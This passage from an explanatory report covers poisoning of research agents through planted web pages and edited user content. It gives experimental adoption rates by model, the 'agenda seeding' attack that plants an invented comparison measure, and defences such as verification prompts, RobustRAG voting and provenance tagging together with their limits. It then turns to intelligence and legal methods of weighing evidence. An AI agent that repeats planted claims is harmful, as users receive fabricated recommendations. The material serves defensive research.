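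*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reports a similar gap in product rankings that included an invented concept. When asked directly, most models called the concept fake in 62% to 95% of trials, but it still influenced their rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly identified the manipulation in at most 32% of its reasoning traces in any test condition, and GPT-5.4 did so in at most 2%.

When a research agent is writing a report rather than checking a given claim, it looks for material that answers the question. A planted document supplies that material in a convenient form, so the agent may never consider whether the document is true.

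Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to make DeerFlow verify the information it used. The first was a verification prompt that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, base important claims on primary or independent sources, and qualify or omit the rest. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it.

| Defence | Adoption rate across three models |
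|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Later checking | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped with every model, but the results varied widely. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was still 62% with both, slightly worse than with the prompt alone (57%) or later checking alone (58%).

One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same collection, planted documents included, so it could find the falsehood again and treat it as confirmation. It also ran on the same model as the first agent, and models may rate their own work leniently. On consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers after a successful attack. The models' average rating was 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.30 from a separate judge that was not told about the attack.

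### Results for newer models

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026), Bi, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Each model answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The same false claim came in three forms: a bare assertion, a passage in an ordinary-looking guide or review, and a page with apparent corroboration such as certificates and user ratings.

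| Model | Bare assertion | Apparent corroboration | Bare assertion, cautionary prompt | Apparent corroboration, cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |

*Share of answers that endorsed an invented brand, among runs in which the agent saw one*

These figures include weak recommendations, such as calling a brand "worth considering". Across the ten models, apparent corroboration led to endorsement in 31.7% to 69.4% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 18.8% to 60.3% with the cautionary one. Allowing models to reason before answering also reduced endorsement. With the ordinary prompt, Kimi-K3's overall rate fell from 47.8% to 38.1%.

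The cautionary prompt made agents check more, but still not often. The share of runs in which an agent looked for and found independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%. The researchers could see an agent accept an invented brand and then find such evidence in only 23 runs with this prompt, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. The proportion is uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests that agents checking too rarely is a bigger problem than agents ignoring what they find.

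Chen and colleagues obtained much lower rates for some models. In 264 attacks on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product, GPT-5.4 Mini endorsed it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The two experiments used different models, questions and definitions of success, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 is easier to mislead than Sonnet 4.6.

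A low rate in one area is also weak evidence of a low rate in others. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended an invented add-on for AI agents in 17 of 18 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all 18, but it was also suspicious of real software. In ten questions about add-ons for a real program called OpenClaw, with no planted pages, it wrongly dismissed the program or its add-ons eight times.

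Counting only endorsements can also miss part of the effect. In the most elaborate attack, where planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not endorse the product still moved noticeably closer to what the attacker wanted. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist better.

### Edits to pages that agents already use

An attacker can sometimes use an existing website instead of creating a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o-mini. Such pages made up 17% to 23% of the addresses retrieved, and the same ones came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved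 one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

Without changing the live web, the researchers simulated an edit to one frequently retrieved page per topic by adding a short sentence about an invented product or service to its search extract. When an agent retrieved the page, its report mentioned the invention in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent. The share across all runs was 22% to 37%, because the agents did not always retrieve the page. STORM retrieved it in 76.2% of runs and mentioned the invention in 48.6% of those, or 37.1% of all runs.

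When the agents were shown whole Reddit threads, the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. Their reports still mentioned the fabrication in 30% to 53% of the runs where the altered thread came up.

The topic made a large difference. When it retrieved the altered page, STORM always mentioned an invented roadside assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

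The researchers could only count citations for commercial systems, because a real attack would have meant publishing falsehoods online. Publicly editable pages accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. This suggests that Gemini Deep Research is more exposed to planted falsehoods, but citation counts don't measure how often either system would accept them as true.

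### Cases on the live web

Journalists and researchers have staged several such deceptions in public. BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that does not exist. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. In his own article in the Namibian Sun, he adds that the chatbots sometimes noted the claim might be a joke, and that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

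Researchers in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they began spreading information about it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The researchers also wanted to show how training data shapes answers, so some of the chatbots may have learned about the disease in training rather than from a search.

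Bi and colleagues describe a third case, from March 2026. Investigators for a televised consumer report in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

In all three cases, the subject did not exist, so there were probably few or no pages contradicting the claim, because people don't write articles to deny a disease nobody has heard of. An agent that only looks for contradictions would probably find few or none, but one that also traces sources could notice that every mention leads back to a handful of recent pages.

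After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements reported that people were already posting content to manipulate AI answers, and changed how they moderate. The researchers then simulated such an attack on Co-STORM, using 460 questions adapted from related forums. The agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports, and in 46.5% of the reports for which it had retrieved an altered page. It is unknown how often the real posts have changed an AI system's answer.

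## Resisting planted documents

Analysts and courts have long dealt with fabricated evidence, mainly by checking whether a particular item is genuine. Most defences for AI systems instead limit how much any single document can change the answer.

### Questions analysts ask about deception

Randy Pherson, a former US intelligence analyst, devised a technique called deception detection. Analysts use four checklists to decide whether someone may be trying to fool them, as The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* explains. The technique also appears in *Structured Analytic Techniques*, a textbook by Pherson and Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA. Deception detection is most useful when accepting one new report would overturn an existing conclusion, as accepting D6 would in the Norvale case.

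The table condenses the questions and applies them to D6. In this example, the agent has searched for the institute and found no trace of it outside its own website, and the page includes no readings from the generators.

| Checklist | Main questions | Answers for D6 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Who gains if readers believe the claim? Can they reach those readers? What would exposure cost them? | Anyone who wants to hide a stoppage would gain. Publishing a page is easy, and an anonymous publisher risks little. |
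| Past opposition practices | Has the suspected deceiver done this before? Does this case fit the pattern? | Unknown, because the agent doesn't know who the publisher is. |
| Manipulability of sources | Did the source have direct access? Could a deceiver control it or feed it information? | Nothing shows that anyone from the institute visited the plant. |
| Evaluation of evidence | Do other sources support the claim or conflict with it? Is any expected evidence missing? | The fall in power fits, but no other document mentions generators, and a real study would probably include readings from them. |

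These answers justify suspicion, but they don't show that D6 is false. A document posted by an honest engineer with a new website could get much the same answers.

Asking about past practice can also mislead. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq deceived American analysts about its weapons, and they underestimated its nuclear programme. Determined not to be fooled again, they later discounted the true explanation for the aluminium tubes. A history of deception makes a new deception more likely, but an analyst still needs evidence about the case at hand.

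It is unclear how often the checklists catch a deceiver. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) applied experimental psychology to military deception and concluded that the deceiver has a clear advantage. Speakers at a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described several behavioural techniques for intelligence work, including ways to detect deception. None had undergone a careful field evaluation. Pherson's checklists may well lack one too, though the speakers were not discussing them in particular.

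### Authentication in court

Courts require the party that offers an item to authenticate it, or show that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2011), the party must produce enough evidence to support that finding. For example, a witness might recognise the item, or someone who knows a person's handwriting might identify it. The threshold is low because the jury can still decide that the item is fake.

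Lawyers often rely on a chain of custody for items that are easy to swap or alter, such as drug samples. It records everyone who held the item between its collection and the trial, and what they did with it. A research agent can keep a similar record by saving each page with its address, the time of retrieval and a checksum, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the text. This record starts when the agent fetches the page, so it proves what the agent read but not who wrote the page.

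Convincing AI-generated fakes have led American rule-makers to consider a stricter test for authenticating evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a working draft. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. In May 2026, the committee decided not to propose the change yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem.

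The first step prevents parties from challenging every recording without a reason. The draft's commentary also discusses the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get when the existence of fakes leads jurors to distrust everything. In the Norvale case, the operator could claim that the newspaper had invented its two workers. Under the draft's approach, the agent would ask for a specific reason to believe this before demanding proof that the workers exist.

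D6 would fail this two-step test. The agent has specific reasons to doubt that an engineering institute wrote it, and has found nothing that makes the institute's existence more likely than not. Even if D6 had passed, its claim could still be false, since a real institute can be wrong about a plant's generators.

### The forged Niger papers

Forged papers about uranium show how much a simple check can reveal. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained the purported verbatim text of a deal for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the agreement.

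That month, the State Department's intelligence office told other agencies that it had serious doubts about the documents. The CIA officers who received them did not keep copies or send them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts obtained a set only months later. The CIA still had not evaluated the documents when it reviewed President George W. Bush's January 2003 State of the Union address, in which he cited British intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

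The United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in February. IAEA staff compared their form, format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic". Four days later, the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute this finding. It added that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when handing them over.

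Many of the errors required no secret knowledge to spot. The papers had misspelled words, incorrect official titles and a reference to an outdated law. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. According to sources quoted by CNN (2003), a letter dated October 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office years before.

In April 2003 the CIA recalled the three original reports because they were based on the forgeries, so a single check had undermined all three. The check did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium, and the IAEA promised to follow up any new evidence.

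Finding an error is much more informative than finding none. Suppose one genuine official letter in 1,000 names the wrong office-holder, compared with one forgery in five. Finding this error multiplies the odds of forgery by 0.2/0.001 = 200, while not finding it multiplies them by 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8. A forger can use a language model to avoid spelling mistakes, so the absence of such mistakes is even weaker evidence of authenticity. Comparisons with outside facts, such as the calendar or a list of ministers, remain useful, although a careful forger will check those too.

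### How much weight D6 deserves

At face value, D6 is strong evidence against a stoppage. If the agent accepts it as a real engineering report, a likelihood ratio of 1/10 is plausible. The ratio combines two effects. D6 offers an innocent explanation for the fall in power, which cancels the grid data's ratio of 8, and it also provides some direct evidence that production continued, with a ratio of 4/5. Together these make 1/8 × 4/5 = 1/10. The calculation becomes

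1/4 × 2/3 × 4 × 8 × 1/10 = 0.53

so the probability of a stoppage falls from 84% to 35%. Cancelling the grid data alone would have reduced it to 40%.

The ratio of 1/10 assumes that honest engineers wrote the page. For illustration, suppose that honest engineers would publish such a page in 10% of cases where production continued and, by mistake, in 1% of cases where it stopped. Now suppose that a deceiver would publish one in a further 30% of cases, whether or not production stopped. The ratio is then

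(1% + 30%) / (10% + 30%) = 0.78

and the probability of a stoppage is about 81%. If every such page came from a deceiver who would publish it either way, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 84%.

Until the agent learns who is behind D6, it should use a ratio of 1, because it has no evidence that the publisher knows what happened at the plant. If the deceiver in the example published only after a stoppage, the ratio would be 31/10, which would raise the probability of a stoppage to 94%. But the agent should not treat a planted page as evidence for the stoppage just because someone with nothing to hide would have no need to plant it. The analysts who called Iraq's true statement about the tubes a cover story made this kind of mistake.

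The agent should still consider the generator explanation, since an unreliable source can be right. It can use D6 as a lead and look for independent evidence, such as an old environmental permit that lists generators on the site.

### Answering from each document separately

A system that receives thousands of questions can't investigate every suspicious page this thoroughly. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits the damage from a planted document without identifying it. Its strategy, called isolate-then-aggregate, divides the retrieved passages into groups, which can contain just one passage each. The model answers the question from each group alone, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer from its own group but can't affect how the model reads the other groups.

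Counting identical answers isn't enough to combine them, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the groups' predictions for each next word as the model writes. These predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a corrupted group can't outweigh the others by giving one word a huge score.

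The main benefit is a guarantee against any attack within a set limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A simple vote with one document per group shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by *m* votes. An attacker who replaces one document can at worst take a vote from the right answer and give it to the rival, which reduces the lead by 2. After *t* replacements, the lead is at least *m* − 2*t*. The right answer still wins if this is at least 1, so it survives whenever

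*t* ≤ (*m* − 1)/2

rounded down to a whole number. A lead of 6 to 3 has *m* = 3 and survives one replacement, which leaves 5 to 4. A second replacement could make it 4 to 5. If the attacker could only add documents without displacing any, each would reduce the lead by 1, and 6 to 3 would survive two.

RobustRAG's proofs are more complicated because its answers are free text. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and most assumed one malicious passage among ten.

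### Where the guarantee ends

No vote of this kind can withstand an attacker who supplies most of the documents. If nine documents all support the right answer, its lead is 9, and it still wins if an attacker replaces four of them. If the attacker replaces five, the wrong answer wins 5 to 4. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and note that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful honest ones.

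One person can run several websites, so this limit is easier to reach than it sounds. Voting also counts each copy as a separate vote. In the Norvale case, D2, D3 and D4 support a stoppage, while D1 and D6 support continued production. D5 probably supports neither, because a power reading alone does not answer the question. The vote is 3 to 2 for a stoppage, but two of the three documents in the majority are copies. Once the agent removes them, the planted page helps the other side win 2 to 1. The vote also gives no weight to the grid data, which the likelihood ratios weighted more heavily than any other document.

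Later designs try to identify suspicious documents before the model answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another and uses search rank as a sign of reliability. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. *ReliabilityRAG* did particularly well when the attack affected lower-ranked documents.

A planted page that fits the other evidence could also cause the search for a consistent set to pick the wrong one. In the Norvale case, the largest consistent set would be D1, D5 and D6 once the copies are removed and before any weighting by rank. The system would then discard the newspaper article and keep the page with no known author.

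*RAGSentinel* (2026) compares a language model's internal numerical representations of the documents and removes the outliers. It reduced attack success across three data sets and three model families, but its guarantee still requires an honest majority, and it assumes that the attacker cannot query the model that produces the representations. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) instead moves suspicious passages down the search ranking, without changing their text or retraining the search system. This should help if the passages drop out of the set the model reads, but moving them from first place to tenth might achieve little, because rank barely affected adoption in Zhu and colleagues' long-report experiments.

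Research agents search repeatedly, which creates another difficulty for these defences. *Security of Deep Research Agents* points out that guarantees like RobustRAG's cover only one round of retrieval. In later rounds, what the agent has already read affects what it searches for. A planted page can mention a term the attacker invented, and if the agent searches for that term, every page that discusses it will come from the attacker.

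### Changing the criteria of comparison

Researchers at Peking University tested this weakness in the same paper with an attack called agenda seeding. One planted page is a buying guide that agrees with mainstream opinion but adds that most reviewers overlook an important measure, which the attacker has invented. Two more pages explain the measure and report that the attacker's product leads on it. The attacker never claims that the product is the best.

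The researchers built a closed collection of web pages covering 20 kinds of consumer product, with five invented models of each. In every category, one model was clearly the best on the usual criteria and the attacker's was third. The agent planned its searches over three rounds and then wrote a report naming a top pick. In one run about portable power stations, the agent read about a fictitious "Transient Load Stability Index", searched for it, found the attacker's laboratory report and ranked the attacker's model first.

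The researchers did 3,520 runs across all conditions, using three models: Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Each figure below comes from 100 runs. One version of the collection had 18 honest pages per category. The other had only six for the category in question, to imitate a topic that few people write about.

| Three planted pages | Attacker's product on top, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product on top, 6 honest pages |
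|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and a command to the AI | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agent chose the best product every time. In nearly every run with planted pages praising the attacker's product, the agent read and cited those pages, but it usually sided with the honest reviews that contradicted them. In the agenda-seeding runs, no honest page contradicted the invented measure because only the attacker knew of it, and at least 96% of the reports mentioned it.

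The models used the measure differently. DeepSeek included it in all its reports but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs with many honest pages and 7.5% of runs with few. Qwen ranked the product first in 22.5% and 47.5% of these runs, and Kimi in 30% under both conditions. Mentioning a dubious measure does much less harm than letting it decide the ranking. The honest pages came from a single model, the search engine was simple, and the models had their reasoning mode off, so the percentages show that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed against a commercial product.

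### Four defences and their costs

The researchers then tested four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs for each figure. An injection detector discards pages that contain commands to an AI. Query anchoring drops follow-up searches whose meaning is too far from the original question. A verification prompt tells the agent to distrust measures that few sources report and to draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources support.

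The researchers' own proposal, provenance tagging, records why the agent ran a search. If a follow-up search relies on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system tags the search and the pages the agent first finds through it. It also instructs the agent not to let criteria or claims supported only by those pages decide the conclusion. Any page found by searching for the "Transient Load Stability Index" will mention the index, so the mention is not independent evidence that the index matters.

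| Defence | Attacker's product on top, with agenda seeding | Best product on top, with agenda seeding | Best product on top, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The detector caught every page with a command and wrongly flagged none, but the agenda-seeding pages contained no commands. The detector also increased the text the models processed by about 69%. Query anchoring reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but didn't change how often the attacker won. The agent often found the planted pages in its first round, before any follow-up searches could be blocked. A stricter filter would have blocked many legitimate searches, because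 a search for a new measure of power stations is close in meaning to a question about power stations.

The verification prompt cut the attacker's success rate by more than half, and in a smaller test with Kimi-K3, it cut the rate from 30% to zero. A similar prompt also lowered adoption in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. But here the prompt made the agent name the best product less often, even under attack. When there was no attack, 12.5% of the reports written with the prompt had no top pick.

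Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a planted answer does. Suppose that failing to name the best product costs the user 1 unit, or *c* units if the report names the attacker's product instead. Under attack, the prompt reduced the share of reports that named the attacker's product by 11.2 percentage points, but increased the share that named neither product by 18.1 points. If every question were under attack, the prompt would pay off when 0.112*c* is greater than 0.181, so *c* would have to exceed about 1.6. If only one question in ten were under attack, the 13.8 points lost on the other nine would count too:

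0.1 × (0.112*c* − 0.181) > 0.9 × 0.138

This requires *c* to be about 13 or more. A user asking about a dangerous drug interaction might accept that trade, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner probably wouldn't.

Provenance tagging had no such drawback in this test, but it helped much less. Only 21.2% of the agenda-seeding runs triggered it, because in the rest the agent usually found the planted pages through ordinary searches. When the attacker mentioned the measure on two sites, tagging reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system also recognises only acronyms and capitalised phrases as named concepts. If the Norvale agent read D6 and then searched for the plant's generators, the tag would not apply, even though the idea came from a single page. A developer could extend the rule to ordinary claims, but this might cause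 more false alarms.

A defence that made the agent refuse every question would reduce attack success to zero. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore sets a minimum accuracy that a defence must maintain while it reduces the attacker's success. Developers should also measure accuracy on questions that no attack targets, since most users will probably ask those.

### True reports with only one source

The verification prompt requires several independent sources, which works worst for true reports that only one source carries. The two-chain rule that Metales and colleagues tested has the same problem. For example, only one reporter may have spoken to the workers about an accident, or only one laboratory may have the right equipment for a new measurement.

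A rule that required several sources for every claim would do badly in the Norvale case. Discarding only the newspaper article would lower the probability of a stoppage from 84% to 57%. But the operator's denial and the grid data also come from one source each, so a strict rule would discard all three and return the agent to its starting estimate of 20%, even though the three pieces of evidence come from different sources and together make a stoppage likely.

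The agent can avoid this by requiring a specific reason for suspicion, as the draft court rule does. The newspaper has a record of mostly accurate local reporting, so the agent can keep the article at a ratio of 4 and tell the user that the workers are unnamed. D6 has no identifiable author and no record, and believing it would reverse the conclusion. The agent therefore has good reason to look for the permit before giving the page any weight.

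## Comparing rival explanations

The agent has graded the Norvale documents, merged the copies and given D6 no weight. So far it has compared only two answers, that production stopped and that it didn't. The conflict record doesn't show whether the two workers meant the whole plant, so a third possible answer is a partial shutdown, in which some production lines stopped and others kept going.

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst checks each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a table and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer developed the method for CIA analysts and published it in the chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought most analysts start with the answer they suspect and stop once they find evidence that fits it, often without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers equally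 well.

### The eight steps

1. List the hypotheses, ideally with a group of people from different backgrounds. More than seven may be unmanageable. An analyst should drop a hypothesis when there is evidence against it, not merely because there is none for it. Deception often needs this protection, since a competent deceiver leaves few traces.
2. List the evidence and arguments. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that should be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
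3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Fill it in one row at a time, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the table. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move items that fit all of them to a separate list.
5. Read down the columns and try to reject each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
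6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer illustrates the second step with India's nuclear tests of 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that the agencies should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations if India was hiding them.

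### The Norvale table

In this table, a plus means the item is consistent with the hypothesis and a minus means it isn't. Normal running includes the possibility that the plant ran on its own generators.

| Evidence | Full stop | Partial shutdown | Normal running |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, operator's denial | − | + | + |
| D2, newspaper article (with its copies, D3 and D4) | + | + | − |
| D5, fall in power draw | + | + | − |
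| D6, "institute" page | + | + | + |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 0 | 2 |

D6 is consistent with every explanation, because an unknown publisher could have posted it whatever happened at the plant, so the fourth step moves it to the separate list. D2 and D5 count against normal running but don't help distinguish a full stop from a partial shutdown. Only D1 helps distinguish those two, because its denial that production stopped could be literally true if some lines were still running.

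A count of the minuses therefore favours a partial shutdown, but this depends on how the operator's denial is marked, which is debatable. In Heuer's example, about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, he marks Saddam Hussein's public statement as consistent with every hypothesis, since Saddam might say one thing and do another. An analyst who marked the operator's denial the same way would have a tie between a full stop and a partial shutdown.

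### How the marks relate to likelihood ratios

Heuer suggests that analysts may sometimes replace the marks with probabilities. For each cell, they ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis has a ratio of 1 for every pair, so its row can be left out. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

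The earlier Norvale calculation treated every stoppage alike. We now separate the two kinds and assume that each has half of the 20% prior probability. The table shows how many times as probable each document is under each kind of stoppage as under normal running.

| Hypothesis | Prior | D1 | D2 | D5 | Prior × ratios | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.10 | 7/12 | 5 | 10 | 2.92 | 57.6% |
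| Partial shutdown | 0.10 | 3/4 | 3 | 6 | 1.35 | 26.6% |
| Normal running | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 15.8% |

Each final probability is the hypothesis's product divided by the sum of all three products. For each document, the two stoppage ratios average to the earlier figure (2/3, 4 or 8), and the probability of some kind of stoppage is still 84%. The agent can now add that a full stop is considerably less likely.

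The full calculation makes a full stop more than twice as likely as a partial shutdown, although counting minuses ranked them the other way round. The minus for D1 reflects a small difference, since D1 has a probability of 7/12 under a full stop and 3/4 under a partial shutdown, a ratio of 7/9. The differences are larger for the newspaper article and the fall in power, which were marked only with pluses. Each is 5/3 times as probable under a full stop as under a partial shutdown. Multiplying the three ratios gives 7/9 × 5/3 × 5/3, or about 2.2 to 1.

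Grading the marks would not solve this. Many versions of ACH use a scale from −2 to 2 but add up only the negative scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) object in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that this ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 would lose to one with scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

Counting minuses is guaranteed to give the same ranking as the full calculation only if the hypotheses start out equally likely, the items are independent once the hypothesis is given, every plus stands for the same probability, and every minus stands for the same lower one. Heuer calls the count a rough ranking and tells analysts to reconsider how much each item matters. That advice is sound, but analysts must still do the hardest part of the weighing by intuition.

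In the sixth step, the agent removes one document at a time. Without the grid data, normal running becomes the leading hypothesis at roughly 60%, so the agent should check D5 and the generator explanation first. For the eighth step, it would be useful to find an old permit listing generators, or shipping records showing whether products kept leaving the site.

### Tests on analysts and other people

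Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to use ACH after a training course or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a person from an invented region belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which six of these the person had. Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer to compare with their estimates.

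The ACH group was better at judging which characteristics were informative, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more. For example, the probabilities of four tribes that cover every possibility should add up to 100%. A statistical correction worked much better than ACH. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then combined the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%.

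In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work from the same experiment. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. They were also less likely than the others to use the tribes' shares of the population, perhaps partly because ACH has no step for prior probabilities. The evidence was mixed on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Both papers describe the same 50 people, so they should not count as two independent results against ACH.

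Other experiments are also discouraging:

- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants cases in which the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information varied. Those who used ACH were no more coherent than those who used no technique.
- Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared ACH in 2020 with a procedure that took people through Bayes' theorem in parts. Neither improved accuracy or helped people to handle correlated evidence. Combining several people's corrected answers did improve accuracy.
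- Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence.
- Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the table on 161 people. Putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias, while Heuer's layout, which is the other way round, did not.

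An older result is slightly more favourable. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts.

Dhami and colleagues also point out that assessing evidence one item at a time discourages analysts from noticing that items depend on each other. An agent that filled in the Norvale rows for D2 and D5 separately could easily miss that a switch to generators might explain both.

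These experiments give good reason to doubt that ACH makes probabilities more accurate. They are weaker evidence about its first step, generating hypotheses, because participants usually received a fixed list. Heuer designed the method for problems where the right answer might not be on the analyst's list. A task with exact percentages also favours arithmetic more than most tasks do. Still, the burden of proof should be on those who recommend the method, who have had decades to test it convincingly.

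### The case for a visible record

Defenders reply that ACH has purposes besides accuracy. Heuer writes that it cannot guarantee a correct answer, but that it leaves a record of the evidence and how the analyst interpreted it. Two people who disagree can find the cell where they differ. In the Norvale table, they might agree on everything except whether the operator's denial counts against a full stop. A reviewer can also see that an analyst never considered a partial shutdown, an omission that is hard to notice in a fluent essay.

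This is an advantage over an essay, but a table of estimated probabilities would provide it too, and would also show the priors. The record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. Since the trained analysts in the British experiment skipped steps, a completed table may be partly a justification written afterwards. A language model could likewise choose an answer and then fill in the cells to match. A developer can test for this by changing a mark and checking whether the conclusion changes.

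The philosopher Tim van Gelder also objects that the table has no place for arguments about an item of evidence. D6's claim about generators, for example, is a reason to doubt the step from "the plant drew less power from the grid" to "the plant used less power", so it isn't simply another row beside the grid data.

### Evidence charts in court

In 1913, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore introduced a way to chart legal arguments based on evidence. Numbered symbols stand for testimony, circumstances and the facts inferred from them. Arrows show which fact supports which, up to the claim a party has to prove. Separate symbols mark explanations that weaken an inference and evidence that strengthens it.

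A chart for the Norvale newspaper article would show a chain in which the journalist reported what the workers said, the workers said what they believed, they believed what they had seen, and they had seen a stoppage. Each link can fail for a different reason. The journalist may have misquoted the workers, the workers may have lied, or they may have mistaken a brief interruption for a stoppage. The grid data would have their own chain, with the generator explanation attached to the link it casts doubt on.

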